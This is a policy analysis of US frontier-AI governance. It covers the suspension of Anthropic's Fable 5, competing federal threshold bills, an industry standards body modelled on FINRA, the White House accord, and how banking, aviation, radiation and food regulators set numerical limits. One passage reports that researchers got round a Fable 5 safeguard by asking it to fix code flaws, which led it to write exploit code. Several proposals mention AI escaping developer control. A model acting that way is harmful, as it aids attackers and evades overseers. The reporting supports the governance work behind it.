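The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 is the best available case for judging whether test results determine government decisions. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos in June, but the officials building the new benchmark still had until August to define a covered model. Even if CAISI's tests had produced an alarming score, there was apparently no official threshold to compare it with.

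The cyber director, the Treasury and Commerce secretaries, the head of export control and several White House aides shaped the early response to Mythos, according to Transformer, which cited Politico. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, is not on that list, but CAISI's last-minute tests could still have persuaded someone. Fall had reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday.

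The reversal looks even less like the result of a test. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while another official kept pushing for terms friendlier to industry. Transformer mentions no new evaluation showing that the models had become safer. Most likely, technical evidence helped draw officials' attention to the models, and senior officials then decided what to do for a mixture of reasons.

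This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and records at Anthropic or the Commerce Department might show that one result mattered more. CAISI could have cleared this up by publishing its report on the model, but the administration stopped it from publishing assessments that month.

### Proposals for a federal threshold

Several competing proposals would give the federal government a clearer rule. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The plan behind the bill would cover developers of very large models if they earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that California's revenue test misses.

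The draft reuses California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but as a threshold for blocking a model. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of that much harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. Under the California agency's proposal, by contrast, officials would act first and a court would review their decision afterwards. Going to a judge first protects a company from a sudden suspension like the one Anthropic had just experienced, but the delay could allow more damage if an agent were already attacking other systems.

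The proposed FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish frameworks with thresholds for catastrophic risk, meet minimum federal requirements and undergo an annual audit. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), an official could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule. Raising them makes sense if computing gets cheaper and the law starts to cover ordinary companies, but they may need to fall if training becomes more efficient.

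The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and have a new cabinet secretary adjust it every year. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the act would pause all development of systems above this threshold until a new federal department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place.

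| Law or proposal | What it covers | What triggers action | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Models over 10^26 operations, with more duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | The developer's own thresholds | Whatever its published framework promises |
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Models with advanced cyber capabilities | A level on a classified benchmark | The developer may give the government early access |
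| California agency's proposal | Major frontier developers | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious loss of control | The state orders a halt, and a court can review it |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The largest developers | A near-term risk of harm to over 50 people or over $1 billion in damage | The Commerce Department asks a judge to block the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Large frontier developers | The developer's own thresholds, within federal minimum requirements | Whatever its published framework promises, with a yearly audit |
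| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Systems over 10^25 operations | Crossing the compute threshold | Development pauses until new rules exist |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which appeared in November without a named author or organisation, proposes that the government itself define a scale of hazard levels, each with its own compulsory safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to agree on and publish it. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models.

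The document models its scale on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels, which are attractive because they tie a level of danger to a list of precautions. But nobody can yet estimate harm from a score on a hacking test the way an engineer can estimate the radiation dose from a known quantity of escaped plutonium. The document also doesn't propose any levels, so the agencies would have to decide how much harm to tolerate, and six months is a short time to do that. Still, the public could ask why a model was at level 2 and not level 3 on a published scale, which it can't do with the NSA's benchmark.

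The administration's own plans depend on the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. The force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, has 120 days to review the risks and recommend what role the government should play. At its first meeting, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science council to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

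By early December the Force didn't appear to have published any recommendations. Clayton had already rejected a pause and argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harms from AI. The Force's charter calls for addressing threats without overregulation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force therefore seems unlikely to recommend a mandatory federal threshold, though a bad enough incident could change that.

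The Force's report should be due in February 2027, soon after Democrats take control of Congress. Democrats want new limits on AI and may get some Republican votes, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

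## The plan for an industry-run standards authority

Since a mandatory federal threshold looks unlikely for now, some of the companies it would bind are planning their own standards body. The idea comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who wanted the US government to back it. By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to go ahead without the government.

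### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his plan on X in July 2026, about a month after the government forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline. According to TechCentral, he proposed a body that would test the most capable models for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception or other risky behaviour by AI agents. AI companies would fund it. Independent technical experts would hold most board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

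At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The requirement would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to start-ups or academic systems.

A body that can fail a model needs a pass mark, so it would eventually set thresholds as well as run tests. Someone would also have to decide when the tests were reliable enough to become compulsory. The June executive order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, so making them compulsory would probably require a new law.

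Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money because the body would need top researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. CAISI can't easily afford either. Companies might expect leniency in return for their money, but they would have less leverage if the law required them to pay, even after a bad result.

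The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within about a day. Hassabis expected companies to volunteer for testing partly for prestige, since it would show that they were at the frontier. The prestige might attract a newcomer, but a company whose model was likely to fail would have less reason to volunteer.

The new body might not have protected Fable 5 from a sudden government order. In June, Amazon researchers got round one of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, they simply asked it to read some code and fix the flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and once wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, because less capable rival models could do the same. Under Hassabis's plan, testers would have checked the model against a published protocol before release, and Anthropic would have handled problems found later through an agreed patching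 process. That would be more predictable than a sudden order, but the Commerce Department would keep its export powers and could still use them to bypass the process.

Hassabis also didn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. The US could keep an untested model off its own market, but it couldn't recall one that a Chinese company had already published for anyone to download.

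### What is known about SAFA

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave many more details from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | OpenAI's public statement |
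| It grew out of Hassabis's proposal | OpenAI's public statement |
| Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Unnamed sources |
| It will have no government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| It will start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| It will set rules for testing, incident reports and auditors | Unnamed sources |
| It will test models itself | Undecided, according to unnamed sources |
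| It will be able to punish members | Not disclosed |

The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. It adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more. If that account is correct, the lack of federal oversight was partly the government's choice.

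SAFA would reportedly support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, which could be useful even without new thresholds. For example, SAFA could define the "strong argument" for safety that a company has promised to make, so that outsiders could tell whether the company had made one. Members of the working group disagree about how much testing SAFA should add to CAISI's, and some consider CAISI too poorly funded for the job.

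The group has discussed Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, as a possible chief executive. Krishnan had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI" (the FDA is the agency that approves new drugs). ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached him and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. 李 reports only that both were on a list, and that some people on it had not been formally contacted.

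Possible scientific advisers include Paul Christiano of CAISI and Beth Barnes, who runs METR. Both know a great deal about evaluations. But if SAFA certified auditors and METR applied, Barnes would have to stay out of the decision.

As of early December, the companies don't appear to have announced a launch, a chief executive or any rules. The reported timetable runs into 2027, so this isn't strong evidence of trouble. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind. He has called for international standards and plans to spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

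### How FINRA works, and what SAFA would lack

Hassabis and the three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them and watches the markets for manipulation. As Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains, FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

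The law gives FINRA its power:

1. A firm that trades securities for the public generally has to join.
2. FINRA drafts its own rules, but in most cases the SEC publishes them for comment and must approve them before they take effect.
3. FINRA investigates its members and can fine, suspend or expel them.
4. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

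SAFA, as reported, would resemble FINRA in its funding and its ability to draft rules, but it would have no law behind it.

An AI company could leave SAFA and keep releasing models, whereas a brokerage firm that dislikes a FINRA rule can't simply leave FINRA and keep trading with the public. Suppose SAFA wants to require stronger safeguards for any model that completes a certain number of the 40 hacking tasks described earlier. One member would accept a threshold of 10 tasks, another would accept 15 or more, and a third would leave if the threshold were below 20. If membership were compulsory, SAFA could set the threshold at 10. With voluntary membership, it has to set it at 20 or lose a member. In practice a company might accept a rule it dislikes to avoid bad publicity, but its ability to leave would still push thresholds towards what the least cautious important member would accept.

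Nobody outside SAFA would have to approve that threshold. The SEC, by contrast, can ask FINRA to justify a proposed rule, and investors can object before it takes effect. But putting SAFA under a federal agency wouldn't be enough by itself. The SEC compares FINRA's rules with the aims that Congress wrote into securities law, and Congress hasn't decided how much risk from AI is acceptable. Without a law that sets out what to look for, an agency supervising SAFA would have to decide for itself.

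The reports don't describe any penalties. SAFA could presumably expel a member or refuse to certify its auditor, and a contract could provide for fines. But expulsion might just free a company from the rules it had broken, unlike expulsion from FINRA, which ends a firm's business with the public. Expulsion from SAFA would be a stronger penalty if insurers or government buyers required membership.

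SAFA would also need to create its own appeal process, perhaps through arbitration. This would matter most to a company that thinks the testers made a mistake, and would do little for the public, because a company has no reason to appeal a verdict that is too lenient. The lack of an outside body to approve the rules is therefore probably a bigger problem than the lack of a court of appeal.

### Who should have the final say?

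Amodei wanted a stronger arrangement from the start. In June he proposed a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. Anthropic can consistently help build SAFA while asking for a stronger system, but legislators might see SAFA as a reason to delay creating the agency.

Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objects to relying on voluntary rules. He argues that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because countries and firms faced real consequences for ignoring them, and that without consequences the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard". Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a similar case in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. It wants federal rule-makers to draw on companies' expertise without letting those who might benefit from weak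 oversight write the rules.

Supporters of SAFA can reply that a federal agency isn't a realistic alternative at the moment. The White House has shown no interest in creating one, while voluntary rules could start next year. Common rules for incident reports would also be useful to a future regulator. This is a good argument for starting SAFA, but not for keeping it private once a better arrangement becomes possible.

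Zuckerberg thinks even SAFA is unnecessary. He argues that AI companies already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and Meta wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. His argument works best for harms to customers, who can take their business elsewhere, and is weaker for an attack that kills 10,000 strangers, because the company may never face the full consequences.

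Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that frontier companies could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, objected. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), he said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. He warned that this could look like "moat digging", meaning that leading companies would be making it harder for others to compete.

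Competitors can usually agree on how to measure something without much legal risk. An agreement on when to delay or withhold a product is riskier, because customers may lose choices or pay more. SAFA could therefore publish a shared hacking test with little legal risk, but it would need legal advice before telling members not to release models that completed more than 15 tasks. FINRA faces less antitrust risk because a federal agency supervises its rules. The companies have made their antitrust problem harder by going ahead without government oversight.

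Supporters could reply that a narrow exemption needn't cover prices, customers or business plans. The FTC could also review each agreement or limit the exemption to a few years. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but he could address much of it by setting the conditions himself.

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has gone further and accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". He objects to who writes the rules and whose interests they protect, not to having common rules. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Cohere joined OpenAI and Anthropic in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security, whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed.

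### Defining "frontier"

SAFA would reportedly develop the benchmarks for deciding which models count as frontier models and need assessment. Some people in the industry worry that this could keep competitors out, especially developers of open models.

SAFA's members could burden these rivals with rules that don't mention them. For example, SAFA could require every frontier developer to watch for dangerous requests and to be able to withdraw a model after release. OpenAI can do both because its users reach its models through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model often can't do either, because people run their own copies and can remove the safeguards. The rule would have a real safety purpose, but it would also remove a competitor that gives its product away.

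SAFA's motives would therefore be hard to judge from the wording of its rules. A better sign would be whether SAFA set the acceptable level of danger first and let developers meet it in different ways. An open developer, for instance, might show that its model couldn't do the dangerous task even with its safeguards removed.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the rules would at first mostly burden the companies that wrote them, because the first assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open developers. Hassabis's version included an open-source representative, a mostly independent board and an exemption for start-ups. But it isn't clear whether SAFA will keep these protections, and voluntary rules could start to exclude rivals if a government made them compulsory or large customers demanded compliance. TechCentral points out that African governments would have no seat even on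 Hassabis's board, although its decisions could determine which models reached their countries.

### Private regulators with a government licence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different way to use private expertise, in which the government would authorise and oversee several private regulators that compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. An AI company could choose to join one. A company that its regulator certified as meeting a heightened standard of care would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misused its models. An early version of California's SB 813 used much the same idea.

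| | SAFA, as reported | Ball's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bodies | One | As many as the government authorises |
| Government's role | None | Authorises and oversees them |
| Reason to join | Reputation, and perhaps pressure from customers | Protection from some lawsuits |
| Main danger | Members agree on weak rules | Companies choose the most lenient regulator |

Ball thinks a single central regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants different approaches to compete. Competition would also make it harder for three companies to control the definition of a frontier model. He acknowledges the danger of a race to the bottom, and his plan includes safeguards against it. Government oversight should help, because a private regulator that could lose its authorisation has a reason to turn away a reckless client. But officials would need enough expertise of their own to recognise when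 a regulator was being too lenient.

The protection from lawsuits gives companies a stronger reason to join than prestige does, but it also limits how strict a regulator can be. A company that expects to pay $50 million a year in misuse claims might accept fees and precautions costing up to about that much. Regulators could ask for very little if courts rarely held AI companies responsible for their users' actions, because the protection would then be worth very little. If courts often held companies responsible, the protection could leave victims without compensation.

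Ball would also regulate companies instead of individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and a threshold that covers only the most advanced models today will cover many more in a few years. Regulating companies would extend oversight to their internal models and working practices, though someone would still have to decide which companies to regulate.

He also points out that companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly with each other, so an intermediary could help. SAFA might serve as one, but a government-authorised intermediary would probably be easier to defend.

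### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had opposed new AI controls, thereby accepted some shared voluntary commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

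Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that these controls work, and then an outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The last two layers could improve on current practice. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only in certain circumstances, whereas the accord calls for every signatory to have an auditor. A board committee that hears directly from the auditor also depends less on what the chief executive chooses to pass on. But the accord doesn't name a common auditor or test method, so each company can choose its own. It also doesn't appear to set a level of danger at which a company must delay a release. A favorable audit,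 like a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, would therefore be little evidence that a model was safe enough to release.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on some dates, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. They may therefore hire auditors a month before finishing the standards the auditors will apply.

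Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. SAFA could do some of this work for its three founders, and by certifying auditors it could stop the founders from hiring the least demanding ones. Meta, xAI and Nvidia could still choose auditors that SAFA had rejected.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate. A rival has the skill to find serious flaws and a commercial reason to look for them, a reason that an auditor hoping to keep its client may lack. But the agreement would cover only models already on sale.

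## How expert bodies in other fields chose their numbers

Decades ago, regulators in other fields settled on the kind of numerical limit that the White House accord leaves out. Banks must hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets. A catastrophic fault in an aircraft's systems should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Radiation workers may receive an average of up to 20 millisieverts a year, and pork may contain up to 10 micrograms of the drug ractopamine per kilogram. Most of these numbers are based partly on measurements, but somebody also had to choose each one.

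### Banks and the 8% rule

Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, but it's expensive, so banks would often like to hold less of it. By the 1980s many large banks had let their capital shrink relative to their lending. A country that acted alone to stop this risked losing business to foreign banks, much the same problem Anthropic described when it dropped its pledge to pause. American and British supervisors tried to avoid that risk in 1987 with a joint minimum for capital. According to the Bank of England, they hoped that other countries, "notably Japan", would follow.

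The Basel Committee, which then consisted of central banks and supervisors from 12 rich countries, reached a wider agreement in July 1988. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) gives two aims, a more stable banking system and fairer competition between banks from different countries. The rule is:

capital / risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

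The weights reflect how risky each kind of asset is. Loans to private companies count in full, most home mortgages count at 50%, and loans to the governments of rich countries count at zero. A bank with $100 million of each has risk-weighted assets of $150 million, so it needs $12 million of capital. The Committee admitted that it had made "broad-brush judgements" in choosing the weights.

The Basel Committee gave less explanation for the 8%. The agreement mentions consultations, preliminary testing and the aim of soundly based capital ratios, but it doesn't estimate how many banks would fail at 8% compared with 6% or 10%. The Committee seems to have worked largely from the ratios that banks already had. It gave weaker banks until the end of 1992 to comply, with an interim minimum of 7.25% by the end of 1990. It needed a number that would stop the decline in capital ratios and that every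 member would accept.

The definition of capital was a compromise too. Only half of the 8% had to be shareholders' equity and published reserves, and the rest could include weaker forms, such as some kinds of long-term debt. The Basel Committee recorded at the time that one country wanted to count only equity and published reserves and said it would keep pressing for a change.

The Committee couldn't force anyone to comply. The members' central bank governors endorsed the agreement, and each country then put it into effect under its own law. Countries could set a higher minimum.

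### When banks measured their own risk

Banks soon complained that the weights were too crude. They had to hold the same capital against a loan to a thriving company as against a loan to a struggling one, but the struggling company would pay more interest. GlobalCapital's *The Basel Proposals* reports that critics thought this encouraged banks to make riskier loans. Many of the more sophisticated banks wanted to use their own models instead.

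From 2004, a revised agreement let banks, with a supervisor's approval, estimate how likely each borrower was to default and, under the advanced version, how much the bank would lose. Lower estimates reduced the capital that banks had to hold, so banks had a financial reason to keep their estimates low.

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes a good test of how well this worked. The Committee asked 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions to rate the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. Because the borrowers were identical, nearly all the differences in the ratings had to come from the methods banks and their supervisors used.

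The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. They disagreed most about governments, which rarely default and so provide little data. The Committee calculated how these differences would change a capital ratio of 10%. For 22 of the 32 banks the effect was less than one percentage point, but at the extremes it was as much as two points in either direction. A bank could therefore report about 12% or about 8% with the same capital and loans. Its risk-weighted assets would be 50% larger at 8% than at 12%. The Basel Committee (2013) had found roughly the same spread in a similar exercise on trading portfolios with 15 banks.

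This doesn't prove that the banks were cheating. The Committee couldn't tell which estimates were right, because nobody knew the true risk. It also found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' actual risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. It didn't want every bank to use the same model, since they might all make the same mistake at once.

The main limit on these models came in December 2017, after negotiations that Gulf Times calls long and sometimes painful. A bank's own models can no longer reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard method would give, although countries are phasing in the limit at different speeds. Suppose the standard method gives a bank $100 billion and its own models give $60 billion. At 8%, those totals would require $8 billion and $4.8 billion of capital. Under the limit, the bank must count $72.5 billion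 and hold $5.8 billion. The 72.5% figure, like the original 8%, seems to be more a bargain between countries than the result of a calculation.

Regulators kept the 8% minimum after the financial crisis of 2008, but they raised the part of it that must be common equity, the strongest kind of capital, to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. They also added a buffer of 2.5% on top of the 8%.

AI developers are now in much the same position as banks that use their own risk models, since a low estimate of danger saves them money on safeguards. Somebody could repeat the 2013 exercise with AI by giving several companies and government institutes the same model and asking each whether it crosses a given threshold. No one seems to have published such a test. If the results resembled the banks', evaluators would agree on which of two models was more dangerous but disagree on whether either was too dangerous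 to release. OpenAI and Anthropic could find some evidence on this if they complete the agreement they are negotiating to test each other's models.

A regulator could also adapt the 72.5% limit to AI by setting standard safeguards for models above a certain amount of training compute and capping how far a good evaluation result could relax them. This would be crude, but it would limit the damage if a company's own evaluation turned out to be badly wrong.

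### Aircraft and the billion hours

The number for aircraft has a much clearer derivation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces it to the British authorities who certified Concorde. They started from a rate of about one severe accident per million hours of flight. They roughly estimated that design faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, and decided that Concorde's systems should do no worse:

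1/1,000,000 × 1/10 = 10^-7 severe accidents per flight hour

This covers all the ways in which the systems could cause a catastrophe, which engineers call catastrophic failure conditions. Adding up every one of them for a whole aircraft was impractical. The authorities therefore assumed that there were no more than 100, and gave each an equal share:

10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

| Step | Figure | What it rests on |
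|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | 1 per million hours | Experience, rounded to a power of ten |
| Share caused by systems | One-tenth | A rough estimate |
| Target for a new aircraft | 10^-7 per hour | A policy choice to do no worse than before |
| Catastrophic failure conditions | 100 | A convenient assumption |
| Limit for each condition | 10^-9 per hour | A convention that every condition gets the same share |

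Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, describes the European version of this reasoning and says the figure of 100 conditions was "assumed, arbitrarily". Assuming 50 conditions would have given a limit of 2 × 10^-9, and assuming 1,000 would have given 10^-10.

Even the historical part is uncertain, because accounts of the past accident rate differ. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a higher rate of four system-caused accidents per 10 million hours. It cuts this by three-quarters to reach the same 10^-7, having decided that new aircraft should be safer than old ones. The other account gets 10^-7 by keeping the past rate unchanged.

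The assumption of 100 failure conditions was still useful because it let engineers check them one at a time, without waiting for an analysis of the whole aircraft.

If an airliner type has 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, a failure condition right at the limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring anywhere in the fleet. With 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes would be six. The FAA stresses that its figures aren't goals for the accident rate, and many conditions are presumably well below the limit.

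Nobody could confirm a rate this low by flying, because it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 10^-9 per hour. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation is only valid if the failures are independent, so the FAA wants manufacturers to look for fires, maintenance errors and shared design faults that could disable both computers.

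The FAA also requires more than a low calculated failure rate. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. And a calculated rate of 10^-9 isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

American regulations require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" but don't set a number. The FAA's guidance gives 10^-9 as one way to interpret the phrase. A manufacturer can propose another method, but the FAA must accept the evidence before it certifies the design. When the FAA first adopted the British approach, in 1982, it emphasised that the calculations should supplement its staff's judgement rather than replace it.

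The worst recent failure of this system had more to do with how Boeing classified a fault than with the numerical limit. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing hadn't classified this failure as catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds, so the strictest requirements, including the rule against single failures, didn't apply. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 revision puts more emphasis on documenting failures and pilots' response times. The limit has been 10^-9 since the Concorde programme.

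A strict threshold for AI could fail in the same way. A company might accept the threshold but decide that a new ability belongs in a less serious category, or that its staff will notice and stop any misbehaviour in time.

### Radiation and tolerable risk

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is a charity, independent of any government, that dates from 1928. It elects its own members, mostly scientists and doctors who specialise in radiation. This helps to keep politicians from filling it with allies, but it also lets existing members choose successors who think as they do.

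In 1990 the ICRP recommended limits in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose that takes account of the harm to the body. Natural sources give the average person 2 or 3 mSv a year. The Health Physics Society, an organisation of radiation safety specialists, explains how the ICRP chose the limit for workers. It compared several doses that a person could receive over a working life, and judged that about 1,000 mSv was tolerable. Over 50 years this comes to:

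1,000 mSv / 50 years = 20 mSv a year

Workers may receive up to 50 mSv in a single year if their average over five years is no more than 20 mSv a year. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year.

The ICRP estimated in 1990 that each 1,000 mSv of radiation gives an adult worker about a 4% chance of a fatal cancer, and a member of the public about 5%, partly because children are more sensitive. A worker who received the maximum of 20 mSv every year for 50 years would therefore have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from a cancer caused by radiation, though few workers receive anywhere near that much. A member of the public who received the maximum of 1 mSv a year for 80 years would have about a 1 in 250 chance. The ICRP therefore tolerates roughly ten times as much risk for workers as for the public.

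Most of this difference comes from the circumstances of exposure, not biology. Workers choose their jobs, get paid for them, and have employers who monitor their doses. Members of the public haven't agreed to the risk and may not know about it. Someone killed in an attack that an AI model made easier would usually be in the same position as the public.

In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP acknowledges that everyone in radiological protection has to make "value judgements about the relative importance of different kinds of risk" (reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*). It treats scientific data as necessary, but also takes social and economic considerations into account.

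It could hardly do otherwise, given how it models the risk. ICRPaedia explains that the system assumes risk at low doses rises in a straight line from zero. Under this assumption no dose is completely safe, so the limit can't mark the point where radiation becomes dangerous. A worker who receives 21 mSv is only slightly worse off than one who receives 19. The ICRP therefore also wants employers to keep doses as far below the limit as they reasonably can. Company safety frameworks are often less demanding on this point. A model that scores just under a capability threshold may not get the extra safeguards at all, even if it's nearly as dangerous as one that scores just over.

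The ICRP can only recommend limits, but in a 2005 consultation draft it reported that its 1990 limits were part of international standards and the laws of nearly all countries. The most important exception is the United States, where the nuclear regulator still lets workers receive 50 mSv every year. That limit follows an older ICRP recommendation, which the ICRP tightened in 1990 after new studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors suggested that radiation was more dangerous than scientists had thought.

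The ICRP (2007) kept the main limits when it revised its recommendations. In 2011 it cut the limit for the lens of the eye from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20, because cataracts seemed to develop at lower doses than it had assumed. Publishing the reasoning makes it easier to see why a limit changes. If the tolerable risk stays the same and each millisievert turns out to be more harmful, the limit should fall. When Anthropic or OpenAI rewords a threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something about the danger or decided to accept more risk.

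In May 2025, President Trump ordered the American nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on the straight-line assumption. Scientists disagree about whether the line holds at very low doses, but even if they settled that, officials would still have to decide how much risk a worker should bear.

### Food and two close votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run, divides the work between scientists and governments. For animal drugs, a committee of independent experts assesses how much residue people can safely eat, and the member states then decide whether to adopt a limit. At the IPCC, by contrast, governments approve the wording of the scientists' summary.

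The members usually agree under this arrangement, but they split over growth hormones in beef, which the United States permitted and the European Union had banned. In 1995 they adopted limits for several hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions.

Codex members had a similar dispute over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. They failed to agree on a limit in 2011, and American officials complained that "political considerations" shouldn't cloud a food safety authority's decisions, according to the US trade representative's office. The following year, Codex adopted limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* describes a rigorous scientific assessment to ensure the residues wouldn't affect human health. 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine* gives the limits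 as 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney.

If one country had switched sides in 2012, the vote would have been tied at 68 each. Under ISO's rules, which don't allow more than a quarter of votes against, both standards would have failed by a wide margin.

The two sides disagreed about what the 2012 vote meant. The American delegation saw the vote as affirming the importance of science and of following Codex's procedures, according to the USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). The head of an American feed industry group said it was only the third vote in Codex's 49 years, according to All About Feed's *AFIA comments recent ractopamine developments* (2012). EU ministers deplored the use of a simple majority and stressed that their ban would stay, according to Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine*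 (2012).

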